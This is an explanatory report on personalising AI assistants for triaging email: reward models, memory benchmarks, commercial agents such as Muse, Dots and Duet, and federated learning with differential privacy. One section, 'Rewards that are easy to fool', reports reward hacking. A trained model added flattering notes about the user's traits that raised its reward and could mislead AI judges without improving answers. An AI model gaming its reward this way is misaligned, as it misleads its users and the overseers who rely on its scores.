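Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, found a way to choose among candidates with much less computation. Their factorised ranking model takes three vectors that the language model has already computed, one each for the request, the user's profile and the candidate, and passes them through a small network of 1 to 30 million parameters. It needs no separate parameters for each user. Judged by ROUGE-L, it chose better candidates than any of four general reward models on all nine datasets. This comparison favoured the small network, which was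 trained to predict ROUGE-L, while the general models were trained to judge overall quality. The researchers also checked the result with BLEU, which the network was not trained on, but BLEU, like ROUGE-L, counts shared words. The same network can also steer the language model as it generates text, intervening only when the next token is uncertain, but most of the possible gain still requires a full set of candidates.

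Jin and colleagues use such scores to decide what to train on. In direct preference optimisation, a model learns from pairs of better and worse texts without a separate reward model. Since most datasets contain only the one text that the user wrote, researchers let the model write several more and often pair the one it finds most probable, relative to an earlier version of itself, with the least probable. Jin and colleagues instead estimate how much each pair would improve an outside score q:

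improvement ∝ (1 − P) × (w⁺q⁺ − w⁻q⁻)

The plus and minus signs mark the better and worse texts. P is the probability the model gives to the correct preference, and w corrects for how much the model has changed since it generated the texts. At the start of training, P is 0.5 and both values of w are 1, so only the difference in q matters. Suppose three texts score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. A rule based on the model's own probabilities might label the 0.3 text as better than the 0.4 text and train the model to prefer the worse one. This rule would instead pair the 0.4 text with the 0.1 text. Jin and colleagues report consistent improvements over standard versions of the method. If q is ROUGE, however, training directly targets that score, so a higher ROUGE score is weak evidence that users would be happier.

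Rezk and colleagues examined whether reward models that rank text more accurately also lead to better writing. The task was to write titles for researchers' abstracts. The shared reward model ranked pairs of titles correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for Bose's personal weights. Yet when each was used to steer a model with 7 billion parameters, the titles had almost the same ROUGE-1 score, 45.96 and 45.97 out of 100, against 45.46 without steering. The steering may have been too weak to make much difference. The ranking test also favours a shared model, because each rejected title came from another paper on a similar subject, and understanding the abstract often helps more in picking the right title than knowing the author's style.

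The best titles, with a score of 48.90, came from a model that had several of the author's earlier choices in its prompt. This is also personalisation, and it is close to the written memory that many assistants now use. It helped only larger models, and with 0.5 billion parameters the same prompt slightly lowered the score. Information about the user can therefore still be useful, even though Rezk and colleagues found that unpersonalised reward models often match personal ones. For triage, the ranking results matter more than the writing results, because an inbox assistant mostly puts other people's messages in order.

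Overlap with a user's own text is a crude measure. If Tomas once wrote the headline "Steel prices rise again", "Steel prices fall again" gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.75 despite meaning the opposite, while the paraphrase "Another increase in the cost of steel" gets 0.18. Relying on overlap also means assuming that people want to read the kind of text they write. Ruth might write long, careful emails and still want her morning summary in three lines.

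### Rewards that are easy to fool

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to measure personal preference more directly. They took 2,830 questions from an existing dataset that lists what each person asking wanted the answer to cover. For each question, they had the language model Gemini-3-Flash write one answer that met those criteria and another that avoided them. Human annotators scored the answers on the personal criteria, giving the first kind an average of 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the second kind about 1.5. None of the existing reward models they tested chose the answer that met the criteria more than 75.9 per cent of the time in any of the three subject areas, and five that they had trained on preference data for this task scored between 49 and 68 per cent.

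Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models do poorly at personalisation. But by default they did not show the models the user's profile, because standard reward models are not built to use one and scored lower when given it. If the preferences were purely personal, a model with no information about the user should score 50 per cent. A score of 76 per cent means that a model can predict much of what people want from the question alone, or that the preferred answers are better in general. The annotators did rate the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness. Gemini-3-Flash also came first in all three areas, perhaps because the preferred answers fit its own standard of completeness. The specially trained models' low scores are not a fair test of learning about a person either, because the dataset has only one question per user.

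A reward model that does see the profile can fail in another way. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model using a Bradley–Terry reward model that favoured personalised answers. The language model learned to add a short note mentioning the user's traits, which raised the reward considerably but barely improved the answer. An inbox assistant with the same fault might put the wrong message first and explain that it did so because Ruth pays the bills. Zhu and colleagues observed that such notes can also mislead a language model acting as judge, so this kind of judge is a poor check on the problem.

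One study replaced a single score with a reward model that writes a critique and then marks helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness separately. The language model revises its answer in response and learns from both versions. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this raised the win rate against GPT-4o, corrected for answer length, from about 53 to 64 per cent. GPT-4.1 judged the answers and agreed reasonably well with three human experts, but the users were written personas and did not judge the answers.

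The risk is greatest when the same reward model both guides the writing and scores it. Rezk and colleagues tried this by steering the 7-billion-parameter model with GenARM, a shared reward model. GenARM scored the titles it had guided higher than unguided ones in 99.8 per cent of cases, although their overlap with the authors' real titles had fallen slightly, from 45.5 to 45.2.

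## Tests of assistants that keep a memory of their user

In the offline experiments on writing titles, the model that performed best had some of the author's earlier choices in its prompt. Assistants with a text memory work on the same principle, and all users share the same model parameters. Ruth can open such a memory and correct a sentence in it, which she could not do with an adapter.

### From a remark to a triage decision

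Suppose Ruth tells her assistant in March to put invoices first, except in audit week, when the auditor comes first. In June, a supplier's invoice arrives during audit week. The assistant can go wrong at any of the five steps between her instruction and its decision about the invoice.

1. After the March conversation, a model reads the transcript and writes a note. If it writes only "Ruth wants invoices first", the exception is gone.
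2. As notes pile up, the model merges duplicates and replaces old entries. It might mistake the rule about audit week for a remark about last year's audit and delete it.
3. When the invoice arrives, the system searches the notes, often using the message itself as the query. It easily finds the rule about invoices but may miss a separate note about the auditor.
4. The system adds the notes it found to the prompt, along with the email and its general instructions. Space is limited, so it may cut off the note that mattered.
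5. The model decides whether the invoice needs attention now, later or never. It may have the whole rule in front of it and still not check the calendar to see whether this is audit week.

If each of the five steps independently preserves the exception 90 per cent of the time, all five preserve it only 59 per cent of the time.

The search step is the least intuitive. A keyword method such as BM25 ranks notes by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. An embedding method turns each text into a long list of numbers and compares the directions of the two lists:

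similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

If each text were represented by only two numbers, the invoice might be (0.9, 0.1), the note about invoices (0.8, 0.2) and the note about the auditor (0.3, 0.9). The invoice would have a similarity of 0.99 to the first note and 0.42 to the second. Both methods find notes that resemble the message, so they may miss a note that should change the decision but does not resemble the message.

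Designs also differ in how they organise the notes and when they update them. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PraxisMem, which keeps text files for current facts about the user, dated events and the procedures the user wants for each application. An index links the current facts to the events behind them. In the paper's tests, most systems updated their memory at the end of each session. One of them, A-Mem, took about two hours, so a rule that Ruth gave at nine might not apply to mail arriving at ten.

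A failure to save information is easy to mistake for a failure to retrieve it. In one case from Qin and colleagues, an assistant had to answer a message from a colleague called Darren. It searched its notes repeatedly but found neither who he was nor how the user liked to acknowledge such messages, because it had never saved either fact there. Both remained only in an archive of old conversations. Qin and colleagues classify this as a retrieval failure, but a better search of the same notes would not have helped.

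### AI Inbox, Duet, Muse and Dots

Several companies now sell assistants that are supposed to identify what matters to a user. One is Gmail's AI Inbox, which summarizes emails and detects tasks.

The other three are agents that work across a user's accounts without waiting for a request. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September, and Anthropic announced Claude Duet on 21 October, as Shao (2026) reports in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*. Meta's chief executive said that month that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent, and that about a quarter used the service on a given day. These figures measure demand for Muse, not how well it identifies what is important.

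Anthropic's Duet starts with whatever Claude already remembers about the user. On the product page, *Claude Duet*, Anthropic promises a briefing every morning and then silence "until something needs you". It says Duet waits for the user's approval "when it matters", and gives the example of a café owner who has to approve a $640 permit fee. The page is an advertisement, and its sample briefing shows what Anthropic wants Duet to do but doesn't show how often Duet succeeds.

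Duet checks connected accounts every few hours, according to Shao, because continual checking would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster. If the interval is three hours and messages arrive at random times, a message waits an hour and a half on average before Duet sees it. That delay is fine for an invoice but could be too long for a notice that school is closing early, even if Duet correctly judges the notice to be urgent.

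According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, users can see everything Claude remembers, organized by topic, and edit or delete any item. Claude leaves out subjects such as health and beliefs unless the user chooses to include them. Even then, it will not store government identification numbers, criminal history or immigration status, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*. These protections are sensible, but they make it harder for Claude to triage messages. If Ruth's daughter has a medical condition, the default setting may keep out the fact that makes a message from the clinic urgent.

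Dots also start with existing memory, in this case from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that a dot learns how its user likes to work, and that the user decides what it may do alone, reviews its work and can pause it. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users can write custom rules and that a separate check happens before a dot acts. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "remarkably capable", which is also advertising. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* that they became available on the $20-a-month Plus plan on 2 December.

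Meta's agent Muse plans each request and carries out the plan once the user has authorised it. Schenck (2026) reports in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that a second agent, Sentinel, is meant to stop Muse from doing anything the user has not approved. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine and that Meta has promised to keep conversations separate from advertising. Bell (2026) explains in *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* that users who don't want to open their whole inbox to Muse can give it its own address and share only chosen messages. This is better for privacy, but Muse cannot find a relevant message that the user overlooked and didn't share.

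All three companies put the most emphasis on having the user approve actions. An approval step lets Ruth stop a payment or an unwise reply. It doesn't help with a message that the agent rated unimportant and left out of the morning briefing, because there is no action for her to approve. None of the three companies appears to have published figures on how often its agent gets urgency wrong.

### A simulated year with one assistant

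Qin and colleagues built the PraxisMemBench benchmark to test whether an assistant can use what it has learned about a user over many months. It covers two kinds of memory. Personal memory holds facts and preferences, such as who the user's roommate is. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, such as the headings the user wants in an email digest.

The test set has 20 fictional users with 25 sessions each, spread over about a year in the paper's example. The 20 applications include email, a calendar, shopping and travel booking. In 360 of the 500 sessions, the assistant has to use an application or produce a document, and 303 of those tasks need both kinds of memory. The other 140 sessions ask questions about the user's past. A language model plays the user, mentioning preferences in passing and later leaving them out of requests. Mistakes carry forward, so an assistant that deletes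 the wrong appointment in March has to work with the altered calendar in April.

A session counts as a success if the assistant meets at least 75 per cent of the personal requirements and at least 75 per cent of the procedural ones, where both apply. Questions about the past have a similar threshold. An assistant can succeed without getting the whole task right, so the success rates below are higher than they would be if users judged the sessions.

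| Memory method | Successful sessions |
|---|---|
| The exact notes needed, supplied by the researchers | 86.2% |
| PraxisMem | 40.8% |
| As much recent history as fits into 128,000 tokens | 27.4% |
| Built-in memory of the agent program Hermes | 21.0% |
| Built-in memory of Claude Code | 20.6% |
| Memory-R2, a model trained to manage memory | 16.4% |
| Embedding search | 16.0% |
| MemOS | 14.5% |
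| Keyword search (BM25) | 14.4% |
| Zep | 12.7% |
| A-Mem | 12.5% |
| DualMem, with separate personal and procedural stores | 10.9% |
| Built-in memory of the agent program OpenClaw | 9.2% |
| Mem0 | 9.2% |
| ReMe | 7.5% |

The same model did the tasks throughout, so the gap between the first row and the others comes mainly from memory. Qin and colleagues highlight that PraxisMem succeeded about twice as often as Claude Code, but the comparison with recent history is more informative. Pasting in old sessions until the space ran out beat every memory system except PraxisMem, even though 128,000 tokens could hold only about a fifth of a full year's history. This method had far more room than most of its rivals, which could add only 4,096 tokens of notes to the prompt, and it cost nearly twice as much per session in model fees as PraxisMem.

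Unlike most of the other systems, PraxisMem had the advantage of a memory manager trained on 20 other fictional users from the same benchmark. Those users had different applications but the same kinds of task, and the training included model answers showing what to store and where. The result shows that a model can learn to keep better notes, but it doesn't show that the model would keep them equally well for people who behave less predictably than the benchmark's characters.

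These figures are also weak evidence about the commercial agents, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran here with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus in place of Claude. The choice of model matters a great deal when the same model does the task and keeps the notes, as in OpenClaw. On eight of the fictional users, OpenClaw's success rate rose from 10 per cent with Qwen3.7-Plus to 31 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It overtook MemOS, which used the same separate model for its notes both times and rose only from 18 to 24 per cent.

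#### When the assistant decides whether to look

In the main test, most systems searched their memory at fixed points. Qin and colleagues also ran a version with vaguer requests in which the assistant decided when to search. In that version, the stand-alone memory systems searched in only 57 per cent of sessions on average. On tasks that used an application, Hermes's score fell from 26 to 10 per cent and PraxisMem's from 38 to 23 per cent.

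The size of these drops is uncertain. Hermes's figure of 10.42 per cent looks like 5 successes in 48 sessions, although the full test has about 200 sessions of this type. PraxisMem's 23.00 per cent is not a whole number of successes out of 48, so the two systems may not have faced the same sessions. The vaguer requests could also explain part of the decline. The problem is still real for triage, because an assistant has the least reason to check its notes when a message looks routine, and Ruth's note about the auditor matters exactly when an invoice looks routine.

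#### Finding both notes is not enough

Even with the exact notes supplied, the model failed in 16 per cent of the application tasks and 23 per cent of the document tasks. When the researchers also told it which tools to use, in what order, and where to get each piece of information, the failure rates fell to 6 and 4 per cent. Much of the remaining difficulty was therefore in working out how to act on the notes.

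The hardest tasks were the ones where a fact about the user changes how a procedure applies, like Ruth's exception for audit week. DualMem completed about 85 per cent of the required steps when a task needed one kind of memory and 78 per cent when the procedure depended on the personal fact. Poorer retrieval doesn't explain the difference, because DualMem found the necessary personal facts more often in the harder tasks (79 per cent) than in tasks where the two kinds of memory only had to appear together (62 per cent). The comparison with single-memory tasks is less certain because it rests on only 46 of them.

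Over the simulated year, the failures of three systems also shifted from missing notes towards notes that were misleading or that the system failed to connect. These last two kinds rose from 60 per cent of failures in early sessions to 73 per cent in late ones. The problem gets worse when a user's preferences change and contradict older notes.

### A tidy digest for the wrong person

One failure in the benchmark closely matches the triage problem. A fictional user whose work involves drawing asked for a digest of four emails: an urgent note about the studio from her roommate Dani, a client call the same day, an invitation to a loud networking event and a licensing newsletter. In earlier sessions she had said that Dani was an old friend who had just moved in, that she disliked loud networking events and that she wanted uninterrupted time to draw. She had also explained how she liked her digests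 laid out.

MemOS retrieved 20 notes. The first three were near-copies of the request the user had just made, and others correctly described the layout. The sixth was a supposed preference for reassigning tasks automatically, without considering relationships or workload. None identified Dani as her roommate or mentioned the need to protect her drawing time.

The digest had the right filename and headings, listed every sender and subject, and included a priority column. It passed every automatic check of its format and procedure. But it recommended reassigning both Dani's note and the client call, treated the networking event as a simple yes or no, and scored zero on all three personal requirements.

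A user would have trouble spotting this sort of error because the digest follows her own template, which makes it look as though the assistant knows her. If she reads only the digest, she may not open Dani's message until much later. A test of format alone would have given this digest full marks. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate a type of failure, so it does not show how common such digests are.

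In a second email case, the assistant made its mistake before it had ranked anything. The user, Morgan, had injured a wrist and relied on interns to draft revisions. Three of the five emails mattered for a brief Morgan had requested, and the third explained when the interns could do the work. DualMem supplied some notes about delegating work, but the assistant opened only the first two emails. Its brief covered the privacy and file problems but didn't assign the revision to anyone. An assistant that reads only the messages it expects to matter can create the same problem of one-sided feedback that Gmail and Hotmail had, but within a single task.

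### Retrieved memories and a written profile

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates working out what a person is like from using that knowledge, two abilities that most memory tests combine. Models had to choose which of two answers to a question better suited a particular person. The benchmark has 8,298 such cases about 200 invented people, whom the researchers developed from the profiles of 20 real users. Nine human evaluators decided which answer was better for the person described.

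The models took the test with a written profile of the person, with items retrieved from the person's "memory", and with no personal information. The written profile helped considerably, but the retrieved memories helped no more than having no personal information, even though they contained relevant material. Tao and colleagues conclude that an assistant should keep an explicit description of its user and not rely on retrieval alone.

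The conclusion is plausible, but this test understates how well retrieval can work. The memories were posts, reviews and similar items from the web that a language model had picked as likely to interest the invented person, rather than notes of what the person had asked for. An article about hiking is a much poorer guide to someone's preferences than a note that they want short answers. The test also favoured the profile, because the researchers had used its main fields to write the most personalised answers. The written descriptions in AlignX gave its models a similar advantage.

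Models still made many mistakes when given an explicit profile. GPT-4.1 had the best average score, 80 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. On the hardest questions written for a particular person, it scored 69 per cent. Human evaluators agreed only moderately on these questions, so some of the supposed mistakes may be reasonable judgements. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than ordinary ones, which suggests that longer reasoning does not make up for uncertainty about what the person would want.

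### Choosing which part of a profile to use

A complete profile can also give a model too much information. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, November 2026) tested whether a model gives more suitable advice when it sees all of a person's values or only those relevant to the question.

They described each person by 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, achievement and care for others. The profiles came from 959 people in the United States who had answered a 57-item questionnaire, and the main test used 152 profiles chosen to be as different as possible. For each request for advice, a language model rated how relevant each value was, and the system calculated

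s_v = u_v × r_v

Here u_v is how much the user cares about value v compared with their own average, and r_v is the value's relevance (0, 0.5 or 1). The system put the two values with the highest scores into the prompt. It also included up to two relevant values that mattered little to the user, with an instruction to give these less weight.

Suppose Ruth's manager asks for someone to stay late on the evening of her daughter's school concert. Ruth's scores are +0.9 for care for others, +0.6 for security and −0.4 for achievement, and their relevance is 1, 0.5 and 1. The results are 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4. The prompt would tell the model to favour care and security and to play down achievement. (Taken literally, the formula has an odd side effect. An irrelevant value scores zero, which beats any relevant value that the user ranks below average. A working system should therefore choose only among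 relevant values.)

Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured success by the rank correlation between the user's values and the values expressed in the advice:

| Information given to the model | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| The whole value profile | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| The selected values | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Demographic facts were almost no help. In both models, the selected values worked better than the whole profile, but the prompts differed in more than length. The shorter one gave direct instructions about which values to favour and which to play down, while the longer one labelled all 19 by priority. When the researchers removed the instruction to play down certain values, the advice matched people's profiles less well, so some of the improvement may come from clearer instructions.

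Adding adapters to the selected values raised Llama's correlation to 0.52. The researchers trained one adapter for each value, so combinations of 19 adapters could serve any number of users without storing and loading a separate adapter for each person. However, the advice became less well argued. Its automatic score for logical quality was 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the unpersonalised model and 3.8 for the selected values alone. The decline was smaller when people rated a sample of the answers, from 4.1 to 3.9.

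The correlations need some caution. A language model rated which values the advice expressed, but it counted only those that the relevance model had marked as relevant, and the relevance model had also chosen which values to put in the prompt. If the relevance model missed a value that was important to Ruth in a given situation, that value would be left out of both the prompt and the score, so the score would not show the mistake.

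Poole and Jahanbakhsh also asked 51 people to judge how strongly answers expressed particular values. On a six-point scale, ratings for the selected values rose slightly, from 4.44 for unpersonalised answers to 4.62 for personalised ones, and ratings for other values hardly changed. The raters did not compare answers based on selected values with answers based on the whole profile, so the main finding rests on the automatic ratings. They also judged which values an answer expressed, not whether they would want to follow its advice.

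These results seem to conflict with PraxisMemBench, where giving the model a large part of the raw history worked better than nearly all the systems that selected notes. Selection probably beats giving the model everything only when it picks the right information. Poole and Jahanbakhsh started from 19 complete scores and asked a model which of them the situation involved. Most systems in the benchmark had to find a few sentences among months of notes, mainly by their resemblance to the request, and they often missed the one that mattered. When Qin and colleagues supplied exactly the right notes, the success rate was three times as high as with recent history.

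This suggests that when an invoice arrives in the inbox, the assistant should first identify what could change its importance for Ruth, such as the date, the sender or a current deadline, and then search for notes about each. A few standing rules, including the one about audit week, could also go into every prompt without any search, since they take up little room. None of these experiments tested either idea on real mail.

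These studies also didn't follow real people using an assistant over several weeks. The users in Qin and colleagues' and Tao and colleagues' studies are fictional. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used real people's questionnaires, but their participants rated individual answers to invented situations. *PRISM-X* brought real people back after two years, but not to test a written memory. The studies provide no direct evidence on the question that matters most to Ruth, which is whether an assistant's notes make it better or worse at sorting her mail after a month of ordinary use.

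## Trials of learning on the user's own device

Gmail learned Ruth's weights on Google's servers, which already held her mail. Her phone also holds text messages, half-finished drafts and a history of the notifications she swiped away. She may not want to upload any of this, and learning on the phone means she doesn't have to. However, the largest systems of this kind combine what many phones have learned into one shared model, which protects people's data but doesn't fit the model to any individual.

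### How federated averaging works

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the name federated learning to a way of training a shared model without collecting users' raw data. Their method, federated averaging, works in rounds:

1. The server sends the current shared model to a sample of phones.
2. Each phone trains its copy on its own data.
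3. The phone sends back an update, which is the change in each parameter, and keeps the data.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

The average gives more weight to phones with more data:

change in the shared model = Σ_k (n_k / N) × Δ_k

Δ_k is the update from phone k, n_k is the number of examples on that phone, and N is the total number of examples. Because each phone does a good deal of training before sending its update, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than standard training that synchronises after every step.

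Suppose the phones of Tomas, Nadia and Ruth each compute an update to the shared model's weight on market news. Tomas's update is +0.2, Nadia's is +0.1 and Ruth's is −0.6. If they have equal amounts of data, the average is −0.1, so the shared model moves against the preferences of two of the three users, and only a sixth as far as Ruth's update. If Ruth has a fifth as much data as each of the others, the weighted average is +0.08. The size of an update is a poor guide to how much a user cares, since it depends on how wrong the model was and how long the phone trained.

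Keeping the data on the phones does not change what the model learns. If each phone takes a single training step per round, the weighted average is exactly the step a server would take with all the data in one place. With several steps per round, the match is approximate. Federated preference training therefore has the same problem as pooled comparisons, and would still put the manager's thread first for the 55 people who want the newsletter.

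*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that federated versions of direct preference optimisation converge, but a model can converge on an order that Ruth dislikes. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) warns that one global model may not satisfy everyone when preferences differ. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) attributes this problem to averaging and proposes a hidden variable for each user, similar to the user vectors in Variational Preference Learning.

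### Adding a personal part

After the shared weight has moved by −0.1, Tomas's phone needs a further +0.3 to reach its target value, Nadia's needs +0.2 and Ruth's needs −0.5. These corrections add up to zero, as differences from an equally weighted average always do. Averaging removes exactly what distinguishes one user from another, so a personal system has to restore it.

The simplest method is local fine-tuning, in which each phone continues to train its own copy of the finished shared model. Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) tried this with Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*. Their shared next-word prediction model had 1.4 million parameters and had learned from 600 million sentences on 1.5 million phones. Each phone then fine-tuned its copy on the older 80 per cent of its stored text, tested it on the newest 20 per cent and reported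 only the change in accuracy.

Average accuracy rose from 16.6 to 19.0 per cent with the best settings, and 47 per cent of users gained at least two points. Users for whom the shared model had been least accurate tended to gain most. But one combination of settings reduced average accuracy by 1.9 points. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a gate that lets a phone use its personal model only if that model does better than the shared one on the phone's test data. They did not deploy the personal models, so users never typed with them.

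A gate needs a fair amount of test data. Suppose a phone has 200 test words, and on 20 of them one model is right and the other wrong. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between their scores by √20, or about 4.5 words, which is 2.2 percentage points and nearly as much as the average gain. A phone gets far fewer test items from an inbox than from a keyboard, and it has no record of how the user would have judged messages they never saw.

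Designers can also split the model so that the phones jointly train the body, which recognises features, while each phone keeps its own final layer. This is the theorists' formula of shared features and personal weights, except that the personal weights never leave the phone.

Another option is to group similar users and average only within each group. Tomas and Nadia would get +0.15, and Ruth would get −0.6 if grouped alone or something close to it if grouped with like-minded people. The server usually has to compare individual updates to find similar users, which gives up some privacy. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), which trains personal reward models by federated learning, cites both split models and grouping as earlier work it builds on.

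Each phone can train an adapter without ever uploading it. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) combines adapters with federated preference training. The paper criticises earlier methods for either treating all users alike or adding personalisation without working out how it affects convergence.

### What an update can reveal

An update can reveal a lot about a user's messages even though it doesn't contain them. When Ruth opened a message in the earlier example, Gmail's rule raised the weights of the message's three active features by 0.16 each and left the other weights unchanged. Anyone who saw that update would know which features the message had, perhaps including its sender, and would know from the plus sign that Ruth had acted on it. An update based on hundreds of messages is harder to interpret, but Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in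 *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, cite several attacks that reconstruct users' data from what federated systems send to the server.

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose Tomas's phone adds 5 and Nadia's subtracts 5; Ruth's adds 2 and Tomas's subtracts 2; and Nadia's adds 3 and Ruth's subtracts 3. The server receives 3.2 from Tomas, −1.9 from Nadia and −1.6 from Ruth. The server can learn little from any one of these numbers, but they add up to −0.3, the true total. (Real systems use much larger random numbers.) Secure aggregation also prevents the server from comparing updates to group similar users.

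The total can still leak information. If Tomas and Nadia pool their updates, they can subtract them from the total and recover Ruth's. Secure aggregation also doesn't prevent the finished model from memorising something that only one person typed, which everyone who receives the model can look for.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a published result, in this case the shared model. Let D and D′ be two collections of data that are the same except that one includes Ruth's data and the other does not. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set S of possible models,

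P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more privacy. (This ε is unrelated to the tolerance ε in Gmail's rule.) The number δ is a tiny extra allowance, such as one in ten billion. If both were zero, Ruth's data could not affect the model.

For Gboard, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, achieve this in two steps. Each phone first clips its update, shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit C:

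clipped update = Δ × min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

The system then adds random noise with a standard deviation of z × C to the sum of the updates, where z is the noise multiplier. Gboard used a z of 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round.

If C is 0.2, Ruth's −0.6 shrinks to −0.2 and the average for the three phones changes from −0.1 to +0.03. The shared weight now moves the way Tomas and Nadia want. Clipping therefore affects whose preferences prevail, because it reduces the influence of anyone whose data would produce a large change.

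The noise in the sum would have a standard deviation of 1.4, enough to hide the contributions of three phones. When the sum is averaged over 6,500 phones, that falls to 0.0002, so a change that many users want is still clear. A single phone can move the average by at most 0.00003, a seventh of the noise.

Google usually reports its budget as ρ, a measure from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy that makes repeated use of the same data easier to account for. A standard conversion is

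ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With δ at one in ten billion, a ρ of 0.5 gives an ε of about 7.3. Google's guarantee covers one device, so it is weaker for someone who types on both a phone and a tablet. For the two devices together, ρ can be four times as high.

### Why privacy and individuality conflict

Ruth wants invoices first except in audit week. The privacy guarantee that stops other people from discovering this habit in the shared model also stops the model from learning it for her benefit. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-million chance of learning the rule without her data. Adding her data can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million if ε is 1, or about 0.8 per cent if ε is 9.

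Training on more phones does not help, because it makes Ruth's share of the average even smaller. A much larger budget would let the model learn her rule, but it might then apply the rule to other people's invoices.

The guarantee covers only what leaves the phone. Ruth's phone can keep a final layer, an adapter, a personal threshold or a written memory without using any of the budget, as long as it sends out nothing computed from them. The personal part therefore has to be learned and kept locally. This works well when her preferences are an unusual mixture of common features. But if hardly anyone else's mail concerns an audit, the shared model may never learn a feature for audits that her private final layer could use.

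### Gboard from 2017 to 2026

Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) dates Gboard's first trials of federated learning to 2017 and its first formal privacy guarantees to 2022. By 2023, Xu and colleagues had trained more than twenty language models with privacy guarantees of ρ between 0.2 and 2.

In live tests, the private model for next-word prediction in German was 12.5 per cent more accurate than its predecessor. Most of that gain probably came from replacing a model based on counts of word sequences with a neural network. In US English, where the predecessor was already a neural network without a privacy guarantee, accuracy rose by 0.1 per cent and users picked the suggestions 0.4 per cent less often. Adding the privacy guarantee thus did very little harm to performance in a large population.

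Small populations got weaker privacy guarantees. The model for Portugal, with an estimated 830,000 phones, had a ρ of 1.86, compared with 0.45 for Brazil, which had 16.6 million. A phone in a small population has to take part more often, which uses more of the privacy budget.

For most of these models, the server could also access individual updates before adding the noise. The guarantee protected users from anyone who examined the finished model, but users still had to trust Google's server. Only two models, for US English and for Spanish in Spain, also used secure aggregation.

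Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, reported that every Gboard language model in service that was trained on user data used federated learning with differential privacy. Google has since redesigned the system. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a version in which phones no longer compute updates but encrypt the training data and upload it to secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a server's processor that Google's own staff cannot read. Before uploading, a phone checks a public log that lists the only programs allowed to decrypt the data, and outside experts can inspect those programs.

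This no longer fits the original idea of federated learning, because the raw data leaves the phone. In 2024 Google redefined the term around users' control over their data and what the results can reveal about them. The change makes Google's promises easier to check but requires trust in the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current enclaves have known security limitations.

The new system reaches far more people. During 38 days of training a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available, but the old system learned from only 8.5 million of them. It favoured phones that were available often or at hours when few others were. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Because it has the data before training starts, it can also space out each phone's contributions, which reduces the noise needed for a given privacy budget.

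In a live test of an English model, with 3.5 million devices in each group, ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215. At the same δ as before, that reduces ε from about 8.3 to 4.7, which means stronger privacy. Training took three weeks instead of two months. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. So far, Google has used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, and each model it tested is shared by everyone who types in a given language.

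### Apple's tuning of personal systems

Apple found a way to improve personalisation by learning from many users, without collecting what it learns about each of them. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes how this worked for news. An algorithm on each phone ranked articles by the user's interests. A few settings, such as how quickly an old interest should fade, controlled the algorithm and were the same for everyone.

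To tune the settings, the server sent out a range of values for each one. Each phone tried random combinations on its own record of which articles the user had opened or ignored, and returned only the combinations and how badly each had predicted the user's choices. The server then narrowed the ranges and repeated the process, using results from thousands of devices in each round.

One run tuned six settings and cut the prediction error by 86 per cent. In a live test, users then viewed 1.98 per cent more articles a day but spent no more time in the app. A second run tuned 11 settings and counted an article as a success only if the user stayed on it for a minimum time. It cut the error by 23 per cent, and in the live test users viewed 1.87 per cent more articles and spent 0.9 per cent more time in the app. A large improvement in predicting past behaviour can therefore make little difference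 to what people do. Readers may also view more articles without being happier with them.

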